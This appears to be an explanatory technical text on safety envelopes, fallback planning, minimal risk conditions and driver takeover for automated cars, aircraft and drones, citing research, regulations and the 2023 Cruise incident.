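A switch is abrupt. If a car could intervene only by braking as hard as possible, its passengers would not tolerate it for long. A control barrier function lets a safety filter adjust commands gradually. The function *h* is positive inside the envelope, zero at the edge and negative outside. Suppose the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition that the command must satisfy:

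∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all once the system reaches it. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the main controller's, by minimising ‖*u* − *u*_nom‖².

Suppose a warehouse robot is approaching a wall, where *h* is its distance from the wall in metres and *u* is its speed. Since *h* falls at the rate *u*, the condition becomes *u* ≤ α*h*. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at up to 5 m/s at 10 metres from the wall and 2 m/s at 4 metres. If the main controller requests a steady 3 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 6 metres from the wall, then slows it.

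Unlike a car, this robot can change speed instantly. A function for a car has to include the stopping distance, or the filter may call for more braking than the car can produce. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which no command satisfies both the safety condition and the actuators' limits, and provides tests that show, for linear systems, where the filter will always have a solution.

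Singletary and colleagues avoid the problem by basing the barrier function on a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can actually fly. Their system, Guardrails, blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is exp(−β × max(0, *h*_I)), so it is close to zero well inside the envelope and reaches one at the edge. The constant β sets how early the system begins to intervene. The backup was a level 180-degree turn.

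In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails over five flights on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In others the pilot turned hard towards a forbidden area, and Guardrails kept the aircraft flying along its boundary. Guardrails completed all 14 test points. As far as they know, nobody had previously flown a controller of this type on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

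The flights also exposed flaws. The force on the pilot briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real actuators behaved in more complicated ways than those in the model. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene further above the floor than necessary. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

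None of these designs is best in every case. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for systems with little computing power, because safety filters can switch rapidly back and forth, blended controllers are hard to certify, and reachability analysis takes a lot of computation. Hobbs and colleagues, however, see rapid switching as a fault of Simplex itself, and a problem that barrier functions avoid.

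### Following distance and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a road, the envelope also depends on what other drivers do. A car surrounded by others can't guarantee that none of them will hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS has the narrower aim that a car should never cause a crash, provided that other road users stay within reasonable limits.

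One of its rules sets a minimum distance from the vehicle in front:

*d*_min = max(0, *v*_r ρ + ½*a*_accel ρ² + (*v*_r + ρ*a*_accel)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max))

The rear car travels at *v*_r and the front car at *v*_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at *b*_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car accelerates at *a*_accel throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only *b*_min, the least braking it must apply. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

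If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance above, or 103 metres. If the front car is also moving at 25 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it travels 39 metres before it stops, so a gap of 64 metres is enough. A car in fog could therefore keep a safe distance of 70 metres behind a moving lorry while going too fast to stop for a stationary one. For this reason, RSS has a separate rule for areas with limited visibility.

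When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at *b*_min or harder after its response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*_max.

The guarantee depends heavily on the chosen values. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the minimum gap for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. The gap is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g. It rises to 72.4 metres if there is no limit on how hard the front car might brake, and to 695 metres if the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g while the front car can still brake at 1 g. A 695-metre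 gap would be unacceptable on a dry road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because they determine how much risk each driver may impose on others.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, which compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are slowing down, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. With a rear car that can brake at 1 g and a front car limited to 0.3 g, the original formula gives a minimum distance of zero, and the corrected one gives 1.4 metres. The original proof had assumed that the front car could brake harder.

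### Planning a route that keeps a landing place within reach

A system can't keep itself inside a safety envelope if it has lost the measurements it needs to do so. A delivery drone that uses its camera to avoid obstacles can't keep avoiding them when the images become unreliable, and if it just descends, it may land on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a way to plan for such failures before they happen.

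The method relies on a recovery set, which contains states where the system can stay safe without its learned perception. For the drone, these could be states where it has landed away from the road. At every step, the planner computes a normal route and a fallback route that ends in the recovery set. The fallback may use only measurements that don't depend on the camera. Both routes must begin with the same action, so the drone can take that action and still have a fallback if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step. If the planner can't find such a pair, the drone must not continue as planned.

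In one simulation, a drone's vision normally located it to within a few centimetres but could fail and report random positions up to 10 metres from the origin. To reach its goal, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land, and crossed only once its planner had found a fallback route to the far side. A second planner looked for a fallback only after the vision had failed, and its drone crash-landed in the strip. In another simulation, the drone aborted a landing and flew away when its vision failed, while a drone whose planner had no fallback crashed. Both simulations gave the drone a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

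Sinha and colleagues tested the whole method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They had trained it on 40,000 images from clear mornings and tested it in conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor measured how badly a second network reconstructed each image, and they set its threshold by conformal calibration on 100 runs. The threshold limited missed failures because they calibrated it on runs in which perception had failed, whereas robotics researchers have calibrated other thresholds on successful runs.

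They then ran 900 tests. With the allowed risk set at 10%, the aircraft never went more than six metres from the centre line. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The remaining stops were unnecessary, mostly because a large perception error doesn't always take an aircraft off the runway. The monitor hardly ever stopped a run in which perception was working.

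Like other conformal guarantees, this one weakens as operating conditions diverge from calibration conditions, so users would need to collect some failures in rain before relying on the method in rain. But 100 runs are far fewer than the number of images needed to retrain the network.

### When the model or the measurements are wrong

The proofs for all these methods apply to a mathematical model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the proofs no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model. The car in the first example needs 103 metres to stop if it can brake at 4 m/s². On a slippery road that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 181 metres, so a switch at 105 metres comes far too late.

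Wrong measurements are at least as dangerous. If a car's perception system misses a stationary lorry, the calculated distance to the nearest obstacle will be too large, and the envelope mechanism will let the car continue. Such a calculation would also have left out the vehicles that Tesla's software lost track of or never detected. Both kinds of error become more likely outside the validated domain. Sinha and colleagues argued in their earlier overview of robotics that designers generally cannot identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components, which makes safety virtually impossible to prove without restrictive assumptions.

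One remedy is to use independent sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two separate systems to detect any object. If each misses something dangerous once in 30,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each system on a realistic amount of data, whereas testing the combination directly would take about a billion hours of driving. However, dense fog obscures a camera's view and also scatters the laser light that a lidar uses to measure distance, so their errors may coincide when the car most needs a second sensor. Still, different kinds of sensor help more than extra copies of the same one. *GURU* (2026) describes the same problem in nuclear plants, where a software fault can affect every identical copy of a control system, and the established defence is to use different designs.

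Engineers can also assume the worst about anything they can't measure, but they have to know which value is worst. A car should assume low grip when estimating its own braking. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) explains that it should assume high grip for the vehicle in front, because a vehicle with better grip stops sooner. In the RSS example, assuming the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² when it can brake at 8 would reduce the required gap from 64 metres to 25.

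The 695-metre gap comes from assuming worst-case values for every condition at once. Koopman and colleagues therefore divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts, such as dry level motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and calculate a separate envelope for each. In near-freezing weather, a car would switch to a more cautious envelope before a bridge, even without any sign of ice. The proof holds within each part, but the car still has to identify which part it is in, which is the kind of detection problem the envelope was supposed to avoid.

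Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size, as with the visibility alarm. If the measured distance may be 5 metres too long and the brakes may provide only 3.5 m/s², the car should allow 119 metres instead of 103. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the idea to flight-test manoeuvres in aircraft whose dynamics engineers only partly know. It calibrates its warnings on simulated flights so that the pilot has time to abort. But a margin covers errors only up to the size engineers allowed for, and a perception system in unfamiliar conditions can be wrong by any amount.

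A backup can do harm if it acts on bad data. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a faulty navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs and does not intervene when a component it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection.

### Envelopes and detectors compared

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector doesn't need a model of how a car brakes, but it is useful only if unfamiliar inputs tend to coincide with failures. An envelope doesn't rely on that assumption, but it requires an adequate model, accurate measurements and a working backup. The table shows how each would respond to five driving situations.

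| Situation | OOD detector | Safety envelope |
|---|---|---|
| The main controller drives too fast in fog that was common in training | No alarm | Slows the car |
| A lorry carries a carousel, and the car judges its distance correctly | False alarm | Treats it as any other lorry |
| The car fails to detect a stationary lorry | Alarm only if the image looks unusual | No intervention |
| The brakes have worn, but the camera images look normal | No alarm | Intervenes too late, unless the margin covers the wear |
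| Cones close an otherwise empty lane | Alarm only if the scene looks unusual | No intervention unless the car recognises the closure |

The envelope handles the first two situations well, because the car has the right measurements and only needs to act on them correctly. In the other three, the car lacks information it needs. A detector might help with the undetected lorry or the closed lane, but neither it nor the envelope is reliable there. For the worn brakes, a better check is to compare the car's actual deceleration with what the model predicts.

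Using both methods also makes false alarms less harmful. In the taxiing tests, an alarm led to a stop that the planner had kept available, so a false alarm only interrupted the journey. Without a planned fallback, the same alarm could have left the aircraft with nowhere safe to go.

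## Choosing and reaching a minimal risk condition

A planner can keep a fallback within reach only if its designers have specified which states count as fallbacks. They usually prepare several, because a car with a failed camera can do more than a car with a broken axle. A minimal risk condition (MRC) is by definition a stopped state, so a car that only slows down has not reached one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses the broader term "control strategy", which includes both temporary speed limits and minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs).

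### From slowing down to braking at once

Take the motorway car from the fog example, travelling at 30 metres per second. The times below are illustrative.

The mildest response is to carry on with reduced speed or fewer functions, perhaps at 22 metres per second and without overtaking. The car can do this for the rest of the trip, but only if almost everything still works, including all-round sensing, steering, brakes and propulsion. It will be slower than the traffic around it, and a lorry travelling at 30 metres per second will close on it at 8 metres per second. Another fault may also leave it with no backup.

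Leaving the road and parking gives the best final position, since fast traffic no longer passes close by, but the extra driving with a known fault is dangerous. If the next exit is 3 km away, the car needs more than two minutes at 22 metres per second to reach it, and then has to find a space. Some of this driving is outside the operational design domain (ODD), because the junction at the end of the slip road has traffic lights and pedestrians that a motorway system may never have been built to handle.

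Stopping on the shoulder is much quicker. If changing lanes takes five seconds and the car then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it is stationary after 15 seconds in total. The car needs working steering, a clear view to the side and rear, and 150 metres of empty shoulder to brake in. If fog limits its cameras to 60 metres, it can't see whether the whole distance is empty, so it has to slow down in its lane first. Otherwise it could hit a broken-down car or someone changing a tyre.

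To stop in its lane, the car needs only its brakes and enough steering to follow the lane. At a deceleration of 4 m/s² this takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres. The car then becomes a stationary obstacle. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that stopping in a motorway lane is not usually considered safe. They rate the risk lower on urban and rural roads, where the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped cars.

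Braking immediately and as hard as possible requires little more than brakes and something to trigger them. At 8 m/s² the car stops in under four seconds and 56 metres, but the driver behind may be unable to stop in time. If that driver is 40 metres back at the same speed, takes a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at about 37 km/h. If the first car had braked at 4 m/s², the second would have stopped in time.

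Engineers also classify these responses by how much of the system keeps working. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a system fail-operational if spare equipment takes over with no loss of performance, fail-degraded if it continues under restrictions or pulls over, and fail-safe if it goes straight to a standstill. A fail-safe stop can still be dangerous if the car halts in the middle lane of a motorway.

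### Matching the stop to the fault

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) divides stops into two kinds. A car should park outside the traffic lanes if it can still steer, brake, drive and detect objects well enough to get there. If it can't, it should make a controlled stop in its own path. The table below applies this distinction to particular cases, drawing mainly on the consortium's list of faults and on Kröger and Brettin's comparison of lane and shoulder stops.

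| Fault or condition | Free shoulder or parking space within reach | Neither within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor fails, but others cover its view | Slow down, then leave the road and park | Slow down and continue to the next exit |
| Main power fails and a backup takes over | Stop on the shoulder | Keep trying to leave the lane, but stop before the backup runs out |
| Dense fog, with everything working | Slow down, then park or stop on the shoulder | Continue only if the car can stop within its view; otherwise stop in the lane |
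| Flood or fallen tree ahead | Stop short of it on the shoulder | Stop short of it in the lane |
| Broken axle or failed steering | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| Most sensors blinded or in conflict | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| Obstacle too close for a gentle stop | Brake at once | Brake at once |
| Collision with something unidentified | Stay put | Stay put |

A car that loses power needs a deadline for reaching the shoulder as well as a preference for stopping there. The consortium describes a car that loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and exhausts its reserve before it can reach the side of the road. If the reserve lasts 60 seconds and stopping from 30 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds, the car must give up on the shoulder and start braking after 52 seconds at the latest, or earlier if the designers want a margin. The consortium left the criteria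 for this decision to future standards. It also recommends that whatever holds the car stationary, such as a parking brake, work without power.

An extreme fault may disable the automated driving system. The consortium's examples include a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once, and a cyberattack for which the system has no countermeasure. J3016 does not count a stop after such a fault as an MRC, because the system is no longer performing the fallback. A simple stop in the lane is still better than letting the car coast into a collision.

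The designers' choice of fallback determines which parts they have to duplicate. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, model this by rating what each layer of a car retains after a fault and taking the lowest rating:

retained capability = min(sensing, computing, communication, power, actuation)

If a car retains 80% of its sensing and 30% of its steering and braking, with the other layers intact, its capability is 30%. That might be enough to stop in the lane but not to drive to the next exit. The model also checks each direction separately. A car with excellent sensing overall can't safely move onto the right shoulder if it has lost its view to the right and rear.

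Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 causes of an MRM, grouped into faults and disturbances inside the ODD, reaching the edge of the ODD, and events the designers did not expect. With up to eight knowledgeable participants, they worked through five of the causes as trees of yes-or-no questions. In most cases the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach an MRC, but in some nothing would have triggered a fallback, and the car would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits.

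### When the least risky state is still unsafe

European law is inconsistent about what an MRC achieves. The Commission's regulation describes the manoeuvre as stopping the vehicle in a "safe condition", but defines the condition only as one that reduces the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin take the second view, that an MRC is the least risky state available in the situation. If a car's steering fails on a bridge with no shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the least risky option and still be very dangerous.

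A German rule requires operators to remove an automated vehicle from public roads immediately if its minimal-risk state endangers or obstructs traffic. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) argues that every such state leaves some risk, so the rule, read literally, would prohibit automated vehicles altogether. Applying it in practice therefore requires deciding how much risk to accept.

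*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues that a system needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because it can degrade in many ways. According to Kröger and Brettin, the proposed hierarchy runs from less to more restrictive conditions. A car that can still drive to a parking space should not use the stop in its lane that its designers provided for a steering failure.

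Their test of whether an MRC is acceptable takes account of how often the system performs the manoeuvre, how risky the final position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. One simple way to combine these is:

risk = *f* × (*m* + *r* × *t*)

Here *f* is the number of manoeuvres in a given period, *m* the risk of each manoeuvre, *r* the risk per minute in the final position, and *t* the number of minutes spent there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stationary car has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit in a motorway lane and a 1 in 100,000 chance on the shoulder. If we leave out *m*, the risk is 0.5% for five minutes in the lane and 0.06% for an hour on the shoulder. But if a remote operator can get the car out of the lane within 30 seconds, the risk of stopping there falls to 0.05%.

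How often a vehicle stops can matter as much as where it stops. If an oversensitive monitor causes ten hour-long shoulder stops for each five-minute lane stop it prevents, the shoulder stops carry more total risk (0.6% against 0.5%). So the false alarm rate affects whether an MRC is acceptable, even if each stop looks reasonable by itself.

The formula also treats each stop as independent. Fog can stop all of a fleet's cars in a district within minutes, as it did with Waymo's five clustered robotaxis, and a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for five. Kröger and Brettin analyze only private cars but mention this as an additional problem for fleets.

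Sometimes every option is unacceptable, because the car is in a dangerous place and moving it would be dangerous too. Kröger and Brettin suggest that designers should then restrict the ODD so that the car doesn't drive where an MRM would end in an unacceptable state. This agrees with Brettin's earlier proposal to limit remote driving to situations with adequate fallbacks. Restricting the ODD this way would rule out some roads on which the car drives well, such as a long tunnel without a shoulder.

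### The Cruise pull-over of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) suspension order of 24 October, the Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped completely. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, travelling about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

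Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that November. The car's collision detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car responded to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one.

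After an impact that it can't identify, a car should stay where it is, even though it blocks the lane. This car was already stable and stopped, so pulling over could gain only a somewhat better position, while an error about the collision could kill someone. The usual ranking prefers the kerb to a traffic lane because a car is less exposed there, but that ranking applies only if the path to the kerb is clear, and the car had not detected the person under it.

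Driving more slowly would not have solved the problem. The European rules allow an operator to ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, if it can do so safely. A person trapped under the car would still suffer terrible injuries at that speed, so the vehicle or its operator has to establish what is underneath before the vehicle moves.

### What the 2026 UN rules require

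UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, with support from China, the European Union and the United States, among others. The rules consist of two parallel texts, Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR). Under UN procedure, Regulation No. 185 can count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country party to the agreement underlying the GTR, including the United States, must start a process to bring the GTR into its own law or give written reasons why it can't.

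The UN rules distinguish features that rely on a person to take over (ADSF-1) from features that don't (ADSF-2). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 feature must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition by itself if that person is unavailable or doesn't respond. This requirement is stricter than level 3 in J3016 and close to China's new standard.

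Manufacturers must also describe how a feature responds to failures. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a set of June amendments to the GTR, lists fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of automated functions as possible responses. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the working papers show a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², the same rate as the gentler lane stop above, in the same table as fallback to a mitigated risk condition. Otherwise the rules contain few fixed tests. In the session report attached to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria.

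In May, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in tables in both texts. They probably chose "mitigated" because it implies only that the stop reduced the risk, whereas "minimal" implies that no safer state was available, which a manufacturer could hardly prove.

The wording does not settle where a vehicle may stop. Draft guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for a mitigated risk condition than ADSF-1 features. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) disputed this in April, arguing that when either type leaves the ODD, it must aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it to stop. The working group's experts separately recommended leaving out another explanation because the group had not fully explored how fallback would differ between the two types.

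SAE's *ADS* (2026), a second proposal from the same week, points out that the regulation does not define an "unsafe stop location", so a manufacturer need not report when a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition in such a place. Bryant Walker Smith has spent years trying to close this gap in J3016. Requiring a vehicle to aim to stop somewhere safe is better than requiring nothing, but without a definition or a minimum standard, a regulator will find it hard to say that a particular stop in a lane broke the rule.

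The draft GTR also addressed the situation in the Cruise case. After a collision, the vehicle should remain stationary unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that this seems to assume an officer will be nearby immediately. The objection has some merit on a rural motorway, where a car might stand in a fast lane for half an hour after a minor bump. Having a remote operator decide whether to move the car would be better than letting the car decide on its own, but only if the car has cameras that show the operator what is all around and underneath it.

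### Finding a safe place that nobody scripted

The decision table above works because roads have lanes and shoulders where a vehicle can stop. A drone over a city has no such predefined stopping places, and a roof that is usually suitable for landing may be on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for fallback destinations while a robot is still working normally. Large models can recognise unusual hazards, but their response time is several seconds, so FORTRESS queries them before an emergency and stores the results.

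Its preparation has two parts. First, a vision-language model searches the camera image for places that match a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and FORTRESS converts the points it picks into map coordinates. Some of these points are bad, for example because they are close to people. Second, a language model lists ways in which things could go wrong in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An embedding model then turns each of these phrases into a list of numbers, **e**, and does the same for descriptions of scenes that the robot has handled safely. FORTRESS measures the distance between two descriptions *a* and *b* as:

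distance = 1 − (**e**_a · **e**_b) / (‖**e**_a‖ ‖**e**_b‖)

Descriptions with related meanings lie close together. For each hazard, FORTRESS uses conformal calibration to set a threshold distance, so that most of the safe descriptions, say 95%, are further than this from the hazard. It treats a new scene as dangerous if the scene is closer to the hazard than the threshold distance. In one example, a ladder counts as safe, but a person standing on a ladder is close to "worker injury", even though the safe data contain no such accident.

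When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS plans a path to one of the stored destinations. It scores each path by the worst hazard along it and looks for the path with the lowest score. If even that path is dangerous, it tries another destination.

Ganai and colleagues tested how well the hazard check separates safe scenes from dangerous ones. They used written descriptions for boats and road vehicles, and real data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy for FORTRESS with three embedding models and for two reasoning models that judged each scene directly.

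| Method | Boats | Road vehicles | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS has the best result in each column, but with a different embedding model each time. A designer who chose Voyage AI for its score on boats would have got worse results on the real robot than by asking o3-mini. Even the version that did best on ANYmal missed 18% of the dangerous scenes. The thresholds don't limit such misses, because they are calibrated only on safe scenes.

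The main advantage is speed. On a small drone, finding landing points took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing hazards took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, the hazard check took about 0.01 seconds and the path planner took 1.3 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 13 metres in that time, which is tolerable in open air but not near a wall.

In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS produced successful and safe landing plans more often than two earlier methods, one of which ignored hazards like burning roofs during the fallback. It also ran on a real drone, but motion-capture sensors supplied the drone's position, which a drone over a real city would have to determine itself. Engineers must also describe in general terms where the drone can go. FORTRESS can choose among roofs that nobody listed, but only because engineers included roofs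 as a type of landing site. It also draws a fixed circle around each hazard without allowing for wind or moving obstacles.

### Aircraft and drones

A stopped car needs no power to stay where it is. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so the closest it can come to stopping is to circle while its fuel lasts. A drone with several rotors can hover, but if its battery has four minutes left and landing takes one, it must start landing within three minutes. Aircraft must therefore keep sensing, control and usually power working until they are on the ground, whereas a car with a serious fault may need them for only a few seconds.

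An aircraft also has fewer choices as it descends. If its engine fails at 1,000 metres, a light aeroplane that glides 9 metres forward for every metre it drops can reach a field 9 kilometres away. At 300 metres, it can glide only 2.7 kilometres. Circling while deciding where to land uses up height that the pilot or autopilot may need to reach a better field.

A drone's nearest equivalent to braking at once is to cut its motors and perhaps open a parachute. This ends the flight quickly, and little equipment has to keep working after the fault, but the drone lands on whatever is below it. The danger is mostly to people on the ground, who did not choose to take part in the flight.

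Aviation deals with this partly by restricting routes in advance. Twin-engined airliners may normally fly no more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, at their one-engine speed, unless regulators have approved a longer limit. Designers of automated aircraft can apply the same rule to landing places, as Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone did with their simulated drone. FORTRESS uses cameras to check for hazards around a roof, so a drone whose cameras have failed also needs a landing place it can reach without them.

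## Handing over to a person and resuming operation

A car nearing the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) can keep going if a person takes over in time, and a car that has already stopped usually needs a person before it moves again. That person may be a driver in the seat, who has to put down a phone and start driving within seconds. It may be a remote adviser, who guides the car from a control room while it steers and brakes itself. Or it may be a remote driver, who steers and brakes over a wireless link. These handovers tend to fail for different reasons. A driver in the seat can run out of time, an adviser can have too many cars waiting, and a remote driver can lose the connection.

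### The transition demand to a driver in the seat

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for handing over to a driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or sudden bad weather, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, but there is no guarantee that the car will stop in time.

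The system keeps driving during the demand. It may slow down but should not normally stop. It must immediately shut off any film or game on the car's own screens and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. Unless something has failed severely, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing so. During the manoeuvre, it aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The table shows how far a car travels if it holds its speed for the ten seconds and then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s².

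| Speed | During the ten seconds | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 108 km/h | 300 m | 112 m | 412 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The middle row is the car from the fog example, whose cameras can detect a stationary vehicle only from 60 metres away. It has to slow down while the driver looks up, rather than hold its speed for 300 metres. If it slows to 22 metres per second over the first four seconds, it still covers about 236 metres in the ten seconds, but for most of that distance it can stop within the distance it can see. The system therefore has to be able to drive safely for at least ten seconds after finding that it can't continue. For an imminent collision, the regulation requires the system to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

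A sleeping driver cannot respond to a transition demand, so the car must monitor the driver. It must detect at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep just after giving the last sign could be unavailable for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, and at 130 km/h the car travels about 2 km in that time. This does little harm on a clear road, because the system is still driving, but if roadworks appear during those 55 seconds, the driver will not respond to the demand to take over.

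### How long drivers take

In experiments, drivers usually respond well within ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the event itself if there is no request, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Because each figure is an average for a group of drivers, some individuals took longer than the highest average.

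Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average to the takeover time, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres. Participants were one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. This matters because a driver on a real motorway may not have been asked to take over for months. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

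Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, and the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. A long takeover time is therefore weak evidence that the driver needed that long, since some people finish what they are doing before they take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates how fast drivers can take over from how fast they choose to.

A designer needs to know how long the slowest drivers take to resume control, as well as the average. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 people drove at 70 miles per hour. With no emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The slowest would have covered about 800 metres, and a car that followed Regulation No. 157 could have started to stop long before that. Even a small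 share of slow responses can cause many stops. As an invented example, if a country's cars issue a million demands a month and drivers respond to 99% of them within ten seconds, cars will begin 10,000 minimal risk manoeuvres a month on motorways.

Researchers disagree about how much time to give drivers to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use seven seconds, but some researchers report that this leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. In most of these experiments, time runs out when the car reaches the obstacle or some other limit of the system. Under the regulation, the car brakes by itself after the ten seconds, so a driver who misses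 the deadline still has some protection.

### How well drivers drive after taking over

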